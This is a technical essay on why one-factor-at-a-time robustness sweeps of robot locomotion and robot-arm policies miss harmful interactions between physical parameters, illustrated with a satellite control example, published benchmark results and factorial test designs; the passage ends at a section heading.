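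Either part of this change could sharply lower the score on its own. The usual motors might be too weak for the heavier body, and the stronger motors might throw the usual body off balance. If the two sweeps gave scores of 60 and 70, against a nominal score of 100, adding the two losses would predict a joint score of 30, but the true joint score would be 100. A tester who relied on the prediction would reject a policy that handles the combination without difficulty.

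Changing factors together can also produce a better outcome than any found by testing them separately. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician George Box describes an experiment in which engineers made an industrial bearing last five times as long by raising two factors together, the fit of the outer ring and the heat treatment of the inner one. Companies had made such bearings for decades, and Box thinks engineers probably overlooked the improvement because most of them changed only one factor at a time.

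Some positive interactions arise only because one change alone already removes most of the policy's score, leaving little for the second to remove. If a policy scores 100 under the original physics, but falls and scores 20 with either low friction or high mass alone, the additive prediction for both changes is 100 − 80 − 80 = −60. A joint score of 15 then gives an interaction of +75, even though the policy does worse with both changes than with either alone.

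### A satellite that passes every separate test

A system can tolerate very large errors in either of two factors alone and still fail when both are off by 10%. John Doyle published a short proof of this in 1978, and Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the derivation in *Introduction to Multivariable Control*.

A satellite spins about one axis, and two motors control its rotation rates about the other two. Write x for the vector of those two rates, u for the motor commands and y for the measurements. The system is

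dx/dt = A x + B u,  y = C x,

with, row by row,

A = [[0, a], [−a, 0]],  B = I,  C = [[1, a], [−a, 1]],  a = 10.

I is the identity matrix, and the constant a sets how strongly the spin couples the two rates. A simple controller feeds each measurement back with the opposite sign, u = −y. Substituting gives dx/dt = (A − C) x = −x. The a terms in A and C cancel, so the axes no longer affect each other and both rates decay smoothly to zero.

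Now let the motors be slightly wrong. Motor 1 delivers 1 + e₁ times its command and motor 2 delivers 1 + e₂ times its own. The cancellation is no longer exact, and the matrix that governs x becomes

[[−(1 + e₁), −a e₁], [a e₂, −(1 + e₂)]].

Its characteristic polynomial, whose roots determine whether the rates shrink or grow, is

(s + 1 + e₁)(s + 1 + e₂) + a² e₁e₂ = s² + (2 + e₁ + e₂) s + 1 + e₁ + e₂ + (a² + 1) e₁e₂.

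The satellite is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive.

Suppose only motor 1 has an error, so e₂ = 0. The polynomial factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + e₁), with roots −1 and −(1 + e₁). Both are negative for every e₁ above −1, so the satellite would remain stable whether motor 1 delivered a hundredth of its command or a hundred times as much. The same holds for motor 2, so a one-factor test would rate the controller as extremely robust.

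With e₁ = 0.1 and e₂ = −0.1, the constant term is 1 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 101 × 0.01 = −0.01, so the satellite is unstable. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* swaps the signs of the errors and confirms the instability numerically, with roots at −2.005 and +0.005. At this size of error the instability is slow, and a disturbance takes about 139 time units to double. At errors of plus and minus 0.2, the positive root is about 1.01, and doubling takes less than one time unit.

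Like the invented walking scores, the constant term consists of a baseline of 1, separate effects e₁ and e₂, and an interaction of 101 e₁e₂, which vanishes whenever either error is zero. The matrix shows where the interaction comes from. An error in only one motor lets one axis disturb the other, but the disturbance can't travel back. When both motors have errors, it can travel back, and if the errors have opposite signs, each axis amplifies the disturbance it receives from the other.

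The direction of the joint change therefore matters. If both motors are 10 percent too strong, the constant term is 2.21, and if both are 10 percent too weak, it is 1.81, so the satellite is stable in either case. If the errors are equal in size but opposite in sign, the satellite becomes unstable once their size exceeds 1/√(a² + 1), which is just under 10 percent. If one motor is 50 percent too strong, the satellite becomes unstable once the other is more than about 2.9 percent too weak.

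A lecture in NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) uses the same satellite to warn engineers that margins measured one loop at a time can be too optimistic. It also includes a less extreme case, a fast inner control loop inside a slower outer one. Here the tolerance is for phase error, a timing shift measured in degrees of a cycle. When the inner loop was six times as fast as the outer one, each loop tolerated an error of about 63 degrees on its own, but only 46 degrees when both had errors at once. When the inner loop was only twice as fast, the separate tolerances were 43 and 34 degrees and the joint one was 21. So in an ordinary design, the joint tolerance can be lower than either separate one and still be well above zero, and it falls by a larger share when the two loops work at similar speeds.

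Different kinds of error can also interact. Skogestad and Postlethwaite describe a controller for a distillation column that remains stable with errors of up to 100 percent in both of its inputs at once. But errors of just over 12 percent in both inputs and both outputs can destabilise it.

The satellite example shows that a system can be stable under any change in either factor alone, yet unstable under small changes in both. It doesn't prove that a learned walker has a similar weakness. The satellite is a linear system with a controller that engineers wouldn't choose, and standard calculations reveal the problem in advance. At steady state, the feedback loop amplifies some signals about tenfold, which is a recognised warning sign. Joint testing is more important for walkers, because a walker controlled by a neural network, with feet that repeatedly make and break contact with the floor,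 has no two-term polynomial from which a tester could identify the dangerous combinations.

### How much of the parameter box is within reach?

Saltelli and Annoni make a more general objection in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). They rescale every factor to a range of length 1, with its nominal value in the middle. The possible settings then fill a square for two factors, a cube for three, and a k-dimensional cube for k factors. A one-factor sweep moves at most one half from the centre, along one axis at a time, so all its points lie inside the ball of radius one half that touches the faces of the cube, and none comes near a corner.

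The share of the cube inside this ball is

π^(k/2) / (2^k Γ(k/2 + 1)),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* works out the values for two and three dimensions, 0.79 and 0.52, and points out that the space left over is all in the corners. These multiply as dimensions are added and also move further away:

| Factors | Share of the cube inside the ball | Corners | Distance to a corner, relative to the end of a sweep |
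|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 52% | 8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 31% | 16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1,024 | 3.2 |

In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues conclude that with ten factors, one-factor tests leave more than 99.75 percent of the space unexplored. They add that the unexplored share is even larger than this, because the figure counts the whole ball containing the test points as explored, when the points lie only on a "hypercross", a set of lines through its centre. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which a chemist who varied one input at a time would never discover.

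The figures describe where the tests can reach, but they don't show that a policy fails in the corners. If the response is additive, the sweeps determine it everywhere in the ten-dimensional cube, including the farthest corner and the rest of the 99.75 percent outside the ball. The tests also haven't shown that every setting inside the ball is safe. If each motor gain of the satellite may vary by 50 percent, the unstable setting at +0.1 and −0.1 is less than a third of the way from the centre of the ball to its surface.

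Volume is also a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has tested a policy, because any finite set of settings, even a full grid, has zero volume. The share of volume equals a probability only if the factors vary uniformly and independently over the whole box. Real robots may rarely have extreme values of several factors at once, and the worst-case objective doesn't depend on probability. The 52 percent figure also doesn't apply to the three-factor Hopper box in RRLS, which leaves out the nominal torso mass.

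One-factor sweeps provide no direct evidence about most joint settings, and the untested share grows with each added factor. Whether a policy performs badly at those settings depends on how the factors interact.

### The case for changing one factor at a time

One-factor sweeps need far fewer settings than a full grid. For k factors with L levels each, the sweeps need k(L − 1) + 1 settings, while the grid needs Lᵏ. Kim and Sreenath's test has 41 settings. A full grid of the same levels would have 11⁴ = 14,641, and each would need episodes from all five of their trained policies.

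One-factor sweeps are also easier to interpret, as even Saltelli and colleagues, who oppose them, acknowledge. These critics also list worse reasons for the method's popularity. Modellers feel comfortable staying near their baseline, and models crash more often when several inputs change together. But crashes are useful because they expose errors in the model. In a physics simulator, an extreme combination of mass and friction might make the simulation itself misbehave, and a tester should find that out before blaming the policy. Joint tests may also reveal an awkwardly wide spread of results, which gives some researchers a motive not to run them.

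Cuthbert Daniel, concerned about precision, suggested in 1973 that experimenters should change one factor at a time only when the effects they are looking for are at least four times the standard deviation of the noise. With seven factors at two levels, a balanced design of eight runs estimates each effect with a quarter of the variance of a one-at-a-time plan of the same size, because every run contributes to every estimate. Precision is a smaller problem in simulation, at least for the noise between episodes, which a tester can average out with little compute, but reducing the noise between training seeds means training more policies.

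Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, found no evidence in the literature for Daniel's rule and tested it themselves. They collected 27 published experiments, mostly from manufacturing and chemistry, in which researchers had measured every combination of the factors. These provided 66 responses, such as the porosity of a coating. They then simulated searching for the best settings in only a few runs, using either a small balanced design or an adaptive one-factor plan, which changes one factor at a time and keeps each change that improves the response.

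The adaptive plan did better than the balanced design when noise was low or interactions were strong. Without noise, it achieved 80 percent of the possible improvement on the responses with the strongest interactions, compared with 39 percent for the balanced design. Both achieved nearly all of the possible improvement where interactions were mildest.

Frey and colleagues defend a different procedure from the sweeps in robustness papers. They wanted to improve a product rather than map its behaviour. Their plan keeps each successful change instead of returning to nominal, so from the second factor onwards it can test joint settings. A tester could instead keep every change that makes a policy worse. With the invented scores, the tester would start at 100, lower the friction and get 85, then keep the low friction, raise the mass and get 20. The nominal-centred test also takes three runs but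 finds only 100, 85 and 80. For the satellite, a search that tries both directions of each error and keeps whatever slows the decay most would also find the instability, in five runs.

Such a search can miss harmful combinations, though. In the knee motor illustration, neither the extra weight nor the weaker motors hurt the policy's performance alone, so the search might discard both changes and never try them together. Frey and colleagues say that the adaptive plan can't separate out interactions or guarantee finding the best setting, and the same limits would apply to a search for the worst one.

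### Can a tester know beforehand that interactions are small?

The defence of sweeps depends on a condition that sweeps can't check. Policies with the same curves can have any joint score, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and one candidate is experience with similar systems. The 66 responses are not very reassuring. Frey and colleagues measured interaction strength as the share of the variation caused by the factors that remains after subtracting each factor's average effect:

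| Interaction strength | Responses |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1 (mild) | 19 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 (moderate) | 16 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 (strong) | 10 |
| above 0.5 (dominant) | 21 |

In nearly a third of the cases, interactions accounted for more of the variation than all the separate factors combined. These figures may be somewhat high, because Frey and colleagues counted unexplained noise in the published data as interaction. Also, none of the systems walks. Interaction strength can differ even between outputs of the same system. In a simulation of earth-moving equipment, it was 0.17 for production and 0.76 for the match factor. So even if mass and friction barely interact in their effect on a walker's speed, they may interact strongly in their effect on its chance of falling.

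A policy can also fail badly under combined changes when the value on this scale is low. The invented walking scores of 100, 85, 80 and 20 give an interaction strength of only 0.14, which counts as moderate. The average effect of low friction includes its effect on the heavy body, so much of the drop to 20 is counted there instead of as interaction. Measures of this kind summarize the whole set of results, but someone concerned about the worst case needs to know about the score of 20.

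Physical insight is another possible source of evidence. For small enough changes it gives some support to the additive rule. If the return varies smoothly, and its mixed second derivative with respect to friction and mass never exceeds some number M in size, then

|I(f, m)| ≤ M · |f − 1| · |m − 1|.

Halving both changes cuts this bound to a quarter. In the satellite example, errors of 1 percent in opposite directions shift the constant term by only about 0.01, while errors of 10 percent shift it by about 1. But M depends on how the return behaves away from the sweeps, and it can be very large if the robot falls. A sudden drop in one of the curves is a reason to suspect that a second change would move the drop closer to nominal, though a smooth curve doesn't rule out a drop near nominal when both parameters change.

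Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, argue that choosing in advance which interactions matter is difficult and often impossible. They discuss a Japanese welding experiment with nine factors and hence 36 possible pairs. Its designers considered four of these pairs likely to interact and assumed that the other 32 did not. Box and Meyer find it illogical to expect researchers to guess which pairs matter when they need an experiment to find out which single factors do. Frey and colleagues also concede that interaction strength is hard to judge beforehand, but they think a rough category is often enough to choose between experimental plans.

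The remaining option is to vary factors jointly, and even a few such measurements can help a lot. In the invented example, one additional run with low friction and high mass together would have revealed the policy's weakness. With two factors, a tester can add all four corners of the box to the sweeps. With Kim and Sreenath's four factors, adding the 16 corners would raise the number of settings from 41 to 57. A bad result at any corner is enough to show that the policy is not robust across the whole box. A good result is weaker evidence, especially if it comes from a single corner. The satellite, for example, passes easily when both motors are 10 percent too strong.

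## Can single-factor results predict what happens when factors change together?

A tester can check this directly by running each change alone and then all of them together at the same values. The most direct test of this kind, Sawada and Kasahara's *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), studied robot arms rather than locomotion. The arms were controlled by vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction as input. We can't use the paper's numbers to predict how often a walking robot would fall, but its method would work for walking robots too.

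### Six changes to a robot arm, separately and together

The arms are simulated in LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies, from PredVLA, with 0.68 million network parameters, to OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, with 7.54 billion each. Under normal conditions, four of the six succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts, and the other two in 76 and 79 percent.

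The six changes affected the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, motor accuracy and the wording of the instruction. The motor change, which combines errors in strength and direction with a delay and random noise, is the closest to the mass and friction tests on walkers.

For each task, Sawada and Kasahara picked ten starting arrangements and fixed a value for each of six changes in each one. This gave 400 configurations, which they used for every policy. Each policy ran each configuration seven times, once with each change alone and once with all six together at the same values. They repeated this at three severities, doubling the size of each change from one to the next, except for the instruction, which they reworded more thoroughly each time. The motor change, for instance, threw the hand off its path by about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres. Each policy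 completed 8,400 altered runs.

Three success rates summarise the runs at one severity. Write S₁ to S₆ for the success rates under the six changes applied singly. Then

independence prediction = S₁ × S₂ × S₃ × S₄ × S₅ × S₆,

single-change survival = share of configurations that succeed in all six single runs,

joint success = share of configurations that succeed with all six changes at once.

The independence prediction needs only the six averages, and it assumes that failures under different changes are independent. Single-change survival requires paired runs because the tester has to know which configurations failed under each change. If survival is above the independence prediction, the same configurations tend to be vulnerable to several changes. Neither number uses the joint run, so the difference between joint success and survival measures how much applying the changes together raises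 or lowers success beyond their separate effects.

### How opposite changes cancel

That difference is an average, so it can hide outcomes that shift in opposite directions. Sawada and Kasahara call a configuration an emergent failure if it succeeds under every change alone but fails under all of them together. A compensated success is a configuration that fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together.

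An invented example with ten configurations and two changes shows how they cancel:

| Configurations | Moved camera alone | Weak motors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | success | success | success |
| 7 and 8 | success | success | failure |
| 9 and 10 | failure | failure | success |

Each change alone leaves a success rate of 80 percent, so the independence prediction for both together is 64 percent. Survival, the share of configurations that succeed under each change alone, is 80 percent because the same two configurations fail both times. Joint success is also 80 percent, but four of the ten outcomes differ from the single-change results. Configurations 7 and 8 fail only when the changes are combined (emergent failures), while 9 and 10 fail under each change alone but succeed under both together (compensated successes).

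The interaction formula for returns can hide the same thing when it is applied to average scores. If all ten configurations succeed at nominal settings, and a success counts as 1, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for configurations 7 and 8, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2 for 9 and 10. The average over all ten is +0.2. A tester who saw only this average would find a small benefit from combining the changes and miss the failures that the combination caused in configurations 7 and 8.

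### What happened to the 400 configurations

Cancellation on this scale occurred in the real data. At the middle severity, 13.5 percent of OpenVLA-OFT's configurations were emergent failures and 13.75 percent were compensated successes. More than a quarter of the outcomes changed, but joint success differed from survival by only 0.25 percentage points. Among cases whose net difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, UniVLA at the mildest severity had the most changed outcomes, with 116 of 400 (29.0 percent). Its net difference was −4 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +2.25).

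The largest share was 34.5 percent, for VLA-JEPA at the middle severity. The changes didn't balance in that case, and joint success was 11 points below survival. The interval for the net difference excluded zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. So the averages were often wrong, and even when they were right, they could hide large changes that cancelled out.

VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity is a good illustration. The percentages that Sawada and Kasahara give for it correspond to these counts:

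| | Succeeded with all six changes | Failed with all six changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded under every change alone | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Failed under at least one change alone | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

Of the configurations tested, 88 percent passed all six single-factor tests and 87 percent passed the joint run, so the single-factor pass rate closely predicted the joint one. But 39 of the 52 joint failures (75 percent) were in configurations that had passed all six single-factor tests, so fixing only the configurations that failed one of those tests would have missed them. The single-factor results were still somewhat informative, since configurations that passed all six tests failed the joint run 11 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the rest.

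Survival also usually differed from the independence prediction, which multiplies average success rates. In the five policies that Sawada and Kasahara plotted, survival was higher than predicted at every severity, by 4.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest. For these policies, the prediction therefore underestimated how many configurations would survive every single change.

That plot omits the sixth policy, PredVLA, because rewording the instruction alone made it fail nearly everywhere. Its joint success never exceeded 1.2 percent, and at most 1.25 percent of its outcomes changed. This low percentage isn't evidence that the changes don't interact, because hardly any configurations were left to fail.

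### How much of this is chance?

Some policies choose their movements partly at random, so identical conditions can produce different outcomes. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 runs for the three such policies (π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA) with a new random seed. The share of emergent failures moved by at most 2.25 points and the share of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The net difference was less reliable: for π0.5 at the middle severity it shrank from −7 to −3 points, and an apparent gain of 5.5 points for SmolVLA was no longer distinguishable from zero.

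They also checked whether hard tasks were responsible by keeping only the configurations that each policy could solve under normal conditions. The two shares barely changed in almost all cases. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single runs, to account for similar outcomes among the ten configurations of each task.

Individual outcomes can still depend on chance when the shares are stable. A policy that succeeds in 90 percent of attempts whatever the conditions would pass six single runs with probability 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and then fail the joint run in a tenth of those cases. That gives 5.3 percent emergent failures and 42 percent compensated successes, even though the changes have no effect. Repeating the experiment with another seed would give about the same shares. A tester could measure the role of chance by running the same condition twice from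 each start and counting how many outcomes differ.

This objection applies to the 34.5 percent and the 75 percent for VLA-JEPA, which may partly reflect chance. It is much weaker for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which aren't among the policies that act at random. Their 27.25 and 29.0 percent are the best evidence that combining factors can change outcomes without changing the average much.

### Walkers with one, two and three uncertain parameters

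Locomotion researchers have run many tests that change several parameters together, but have rarely matched them with tests that change one at a time. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues reported an early and unusually large set of results in their 2022 study introducing M2TD3. They gave each body one uncertain parameter, then two, then three, and trained ten policies per method for every case. They tested every combination of ten evenly spaced values per parameter, which made 10, 100 and 1,000 settings, and ran 30 episodes at each.

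The table gives the lowest return, then the average return, over the tested settings. Masses are in kilograms, and each "+" adds a parameter to those in the rows above it for the same body.

| Body | Uncertain parameters | Worst, M2TD3 | Worst, domain randomization | Worst, RARL | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomization | Average, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 | 621 | 528 | 332 | 2,680 | 2,570 | 380 |
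| | + torso 0.1–3.0 | 533 | 468 | 334 | 2,510 | 1,890 | 660 |
| | + thigh 0.1–4.0 | 284 | 210 | 164 | 850 | 1,500 | 470 |
| Walker2d | friction 0.1–4.0 | 2,830 | 2,190 | 90 | 3,700 | 3,590 | 150 |
| | + torso 0.1–5.0 | 3,140 | 2,310 | 60 | 4,720 | 4,540 | 260 |
| | + thigh 0.1–6.0 | 1,940 | 1,320 | 0 | 4,270 | 4,480 | 210 |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 | 3,140 | 3,190 | −550 | 3,890 | 5,930 | −460 |
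| | + torso 0.1–7.0 | 2,610 | 2,120 | −700 | 4,350 | 5,790 | −80 |
| | + back thigh 0.1–3.0 | 930 | 1,090 | −810 | 3,790 | 5,540 | −210 |
| Ant | torso 0.1–3.0 | 3,840 | 3,510 | −1,240 | 4,510 | 5,250 | −820 |
| | + front left leg 0.01–3.0 | 4,130 | 1,640 | −1,770 | 5,440 | 6,320 | −1,000 |
| | + front right leg 0.01–3.0 | 100 | −320 | −2,380 | 2,660 | 3,620 | −1,310 |

In this comparison, RARL's adversary chose the physical parameters instead of pushing on the body. Its returns were poor even with one uncertain parameter, so we can learn little from them about the effect of adding more. For M2TD3 and domain randomization, adding a third uncertain parameter lowered the worst return on each body and eliminated nearly all of it on Ant.

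Tanabe and colleagues trained new policies for every case, so each group of three rows doesn't show one policy facing harder and harder tests. The training range grew with the test range, and the amount of training rose from 2 million steps with one parameter to 4 million with two and 5 million with three. The table therefore combines the effects of harder testing with those of harder and longer training.

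When only Ant's torso was uncertain, the worst return was 3,840 for M2TD3 and 3,510 for domain randomization. Those results gave no reason to expect the two methods to differ as much as they did when the front left leg became uncertain too. M2TD3's worst return rose to 4,130, while domain randomization's fell by more than half, even though their averages rose by 930 and 1,070 respectively. Widening the set to include new bodies can't raise a fixed policy's true worst return, but longer training and practice on more varied bodies are both plausible reasons for M2TD3's rise.

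### The same test on ordinary policies

Tanabe and colleagues also tested policies from TD3, the ordinary algorithm that M2TD3 extends, after training them only at nominal physics. They report one nominal return per body, which suggests that the same ten policies took all three tests. If so, these results separate harder testing from harder training:

| Body | Nominal return | Worst return with 1, 2 and 3 parameters | Average return with 1, 2 and 3 parameters |
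|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,010 | 400, 210, 140 | 2,390, 1,540, 1,150 |
| Walker2d | 4,080 | 680, 280, 170 | 3,120, 2,700, 2,600 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,200 | −340, −530, −610 | 2,790, 2,630, 2,470 |
| Ant | 3,020 | 2,220, 1,590, −99 | 2,760, 2,280, 316 |

Every added parameter lowered both the worst and the average return, but that doesn't by itself show that the parameters interact. Walker2d's worst return fell from 680 to 280 when its torso mass also became uncertain, but an extreme torso mass on an ordinary floor might have caused the same drop. Tanabe and colleagues didn't test the torso alone on Walker2d or either leg alone on Ant.

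One more sweep could have answered part of the question. If a test combines every level of friction with every level of mass, the decomposition of the return also holds for averages:

average joint return = nominal return + average friction effect + average mass effect + average interaction.

For Walker2d, the average friction effect is 3,120 − 4,080 = −960. Varying both parameters gave an average return of 2,700, a further 420 lower, so the average mass effect and the average interaction add up to −420. If the average return had fallen by 420 in a sweep of the same ten torso masses at nominal friction, the average interaction would be zero. If it had fallen by only 100, the average interaction would be −320. An average interaction of zero could still come from helpful and harmful combinations cancelling out, as with the robot arms.

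The results for Ant's legs suggest an interaction more strongly. Adding the front left leg to the test lowered the average return by 480, but adding the front right leg, with the same range of masses, lowered it by another 1,960. If the effects were additive, the loss from altering the right leg wouldn't depend on the left one, and two similar legs should cause similar losses. The much larger second loss suggests that Ant copes far better with one badly altered leg than with two. However, the legs aren't exact counterparts, since their nominal masses are 0.04 and 0.06 kilograms, and the average for the torso alone has a standard error of 500. Testing the right leg alone would have shown whether it was just the more important leg.

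In Hopper, the ordinary policies' worst return was 2,840 when floor friction ranged from 0.1 to 2.0, close to their nominal 3,010, but it dropped to 400 when the range went up to 3.0. This is surprising, because one would expect a floor with a tenth of the usual friction to cause more trouble than one with three times as much. The foot's own friction may be masking the floor's, as with Walker2d's feet. If the foot's coefficient is about 2.0, every floor below that value produces the same contact friction. Six of the ten friction levels in Hopper's joint tests would then be equivalent, and none of the 100 or 1,000 settings would combine an altered body with a slippery contact.

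### Reading heatmaps for interaction

A heatmap shows the return at each combination of two factors, detail that a worst case or an average leaves out. If the effects are additive, raising the mass lowers the return by the same amount at every level of friction, so each row has the same pattern as the nominal row but is uniformly lighter or darker. Interaction changes the pattern, for example when high mass lowers the return a little on a rough floor but a lot on a smooth one. A dark corner alone doesn't show interaction, because two separate losses can add up to produce it.

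*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses heatmaps of mass and friction for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, as Pinto and colleagues did for RARL. Its method, ROLAH, trains a policy against ten adversaries and improves its average return against the three that lower its return most. All the policies trained at a single pair of mass and friction values, and the heatmaps average results over ten seeds.

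Dong and colleagues observed that ROLAH's return on Hopper fell off symmetrically as the two factors moved above or below their training value of 1.0. The other methods didn't have this symmetry, and their returns dropped faster. Symmetry makes a policy more predictable, but it is compatible with any amount of interaction. For instance, the scores

1 − (f − 1)² − (m − 1)²

and

1 − (f − 1)² − (m − 1)² − 4(f − 1)²(m − 1)²

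are both symmetric about f = m = 1 and identical along the two one-factor sweeps. Only the formula with the product has an interaction. When both factors are 0.5 away from nominal, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The maps are also easier to use for comparing methods than for testing interaction, but even in that comparison, ROLAH's higher starting point may explain part of its advantage, as with RARL in 2017. With no disturbance, ROLAH's normalised return on Hopper was 0.95, compared with 0.79 for RARL and 0.78 for ordinary training. It also started ahead on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d it started about level with ordinary training, at 0.84 compared with 0.85, and this is the only body for which Dong and colleagues don't describe the improvement under changed physics as significant.

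A year later, Bochem, Gonzalez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization of Robot Locomotion Policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, varied the stiffness and damping of the contact between Ant and the ground. They compared PPO, which estimates how to improve a policy from sampled attempts, with SHAC, which computes this directly by differentiating through the simulator. SHAC reached higher returns at certain combinations of stiffness and damping, but its returns dropped quickly away from them. PPO's returns varied less across combinations.

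There is a physical reason to expect an interaction here. If the contact behaves like a spring with a damper, how much a foot of mass m bounces depends on

damping ratio = d / (2√(k m)),

where k is the stiffness and d the damping coefficient. Quadrupling the stiffness and doubling the damping leaves this ratio unchanged, while either change alone alters it. A policy sensitive to bouncing would then do well along a curved band of the map, including places far from nominal in both factors. SHAC's preference for particular combinations fits this idea, but an additive response with one narrow peak would also favour a particular combination.

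PPO's heatmap can limit how strong the interaction could be at the tested combinations, which two flat sweeps can't do, provided that the map includes the nominal values. If all its returns lie within w points of each other, no interaction measured from nominal can exceed 2w, because the formula adds two returns and subtracts two others.

Bochem and colleagues then changed SHAC's training to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The new version lost less return than plain SHAC when they varied action noise and friction one at a time. But they report no stiffness and damping map for it, so it isn't clear whether the change also helps when those two parameters vary together, which is where plain SHAC's weakness had appeared.

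### What a paired locomotion study would add

No locomotion study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have matched single and joint changes as Sawada and Kasahara did. Kim and Sreenath varied four factors on Walker2d, but only one at a time. Chen and colleagues found that a combination of changes reduced performance on Hopper more than any one of those changes alone, but this would also happen if the losses simply added up.

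*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes close to testing the same changes separately and together in Hopper. One setting lowers friction from 1.0 to 0.1, another lowers joint damping from 1.0 to 0.1, and a setting called Hard does both. But Hard also sets the torso and foot masses to 0.1 and the thigh and leg masses to 9.0, and no other setting uses those masses with normal friction and damping. If a policy fails in Hard, the changed masses alone may be the reason. A setting that changed only the masses would complete the set of single changes.

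*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes tests of a real legged robot carrying a 15-kilogram load and, separately, walking on an oiled plastic sheet. The original policy failed all five trials in each test. After adaptation to the new conditions, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. Multiplying the two success rates would predict 80 percent success for a loaded robot on oil, but the reported trials don't include that combination.

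A paired study of Walker2d could use Kim and Sreenath's four factors. A tester would draw, say, 400 sets of levels between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal. One set might be mass 1.15, inertia 0.9, friction 0.85 and motor strength 0.88. For each set, each frozen policy would run once at nominal physics, once with each of the four changes alone, and once with all four together. That requires 2,000 altered episodes per policy, compared with the 30,000 that Tanabe and colleagues ran for each three-parameter case. Most of the variation should come from the levels, because these tasks begin from nearly the same pose every time. Using the same random seed for all the runs in a set would give them the same starting pose.

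The tester would count how often a walker stays upright under each change alone but falls when all the changes are applied together, and how often changes offset each other, as extra mass and stronger motors might. Since locomotion tests also record the return, the tester could calculate the interaction for each set of levels, not just the average interaction. Repeating some sets with new seeds would show how many falls come from chance. Where a fall depends on the combination, testing the six pairs of factors would help identify which changes are responsible.

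It would also make robust training methods easier to compare. A method might flatten all four one-factor curves without changing the number of emergent falls, or reduce those falls while barely changing the curves. If emergent falls were rare for changes of up to 20 percent, single-factor sweeps would be a reasonable guide within that range. If they made up most of the joint falls, as emergent failures did for VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, a policy could pass every sweep and still be unsafe to rely on when several small errors occur together.

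## How can several parameters be tested at a bearable cost?

A full grid of four factors at eleven levels has 14,641 settings, while four one-factor sweeps have 41. Chen and colleagues ran 20 episodes per condition for each of five training seeds. At that rate, the sweeps take 4,100 episodes for each training method and the grid takes 1,464,100. If every episode lasted its full 1,000 steps, the grid would take almost 60 times as many steps as training the five policies for 5 million steps each.

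Several designs reveal something about joint changes for much less:

| Design | Settings for k factors | Settings for four factors | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor sweeps with L levels | 1 + k(L − 1) | 41 (L = 11) | each factor's effect with the rest at nominal |
| Full grid with L levels | Lᵏ | 14,641 (L = 11) | every interaction at the chosen levels |
| Two-level factorial (all combinations of a low and a high level) | 2ᵏ | 16 | failures at the corners, and interactions between the two levels |
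| Half of those combinations | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 8 | rough separate effects, mixed with interactions |
| Random settings | any number n | 59, for example | failures anywhere in the box, unless they are rare |
| Sobol indices | n(k + 2) | 6,000 (n = 1,000) | how much of the variation comes from interactions |
| Worst-case search | any number n | 600, for example | one or more very bad settings |

### Testing the corners

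A two-level factorial covers the corners of the box. To estimate an interaction from it, write s = −1 for a factor at its low level and s = +1 for a factor at its high level. With four factors, the interaction between mass and friction is

(average return at the 8 corners where s_mass · s_friction = +1) − (average return at the 8 corners where s_mass · s_friction = −1).

The first group contains the corners where both factors are high or both are low. All 16 returns contribute to the estimate, and the same 16 returns also provide the other five pairwise interactions, the separate effects and the higher interactions. With only two factors, the formula becomes

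½ [R(high, high) − R(high, low) − R(low, high) + R(low, low)].

This is half the interaction defined earlier, with the low level in place of nominal. The replacement matters because a walker usually does best near nominal physics and worse on either side. With the earlier invented score, 1 − (f − 1)² − (m − 1)² − 4(f − 1)²(m − 1)², and levels of 0.5 and 1.5 for both parameters, all four corners score 0.25, so the factorial estimates of both separate effects and the interaction are zero. But the nominal score is 1 and changing either parameter alone gives 0.75, so the additive prediction for a corner is 0.5 and the interaction measured from nominal is −0.25.

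A tester therefore needs the nominal setting and the ends of the sweeps as well as the corners. For each corner, the combined effect of all its interactions is

R(corner) − R(nominal) − the sum, over the four factors, of [R(that factor alone at its corner level) − R(nominal)].

If this value is strongly negative at some corner, the tester can find out which combination of the corner's four changes is responsible by running all six pairs and four triples, ten more settings in total.

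### Testing half the corners

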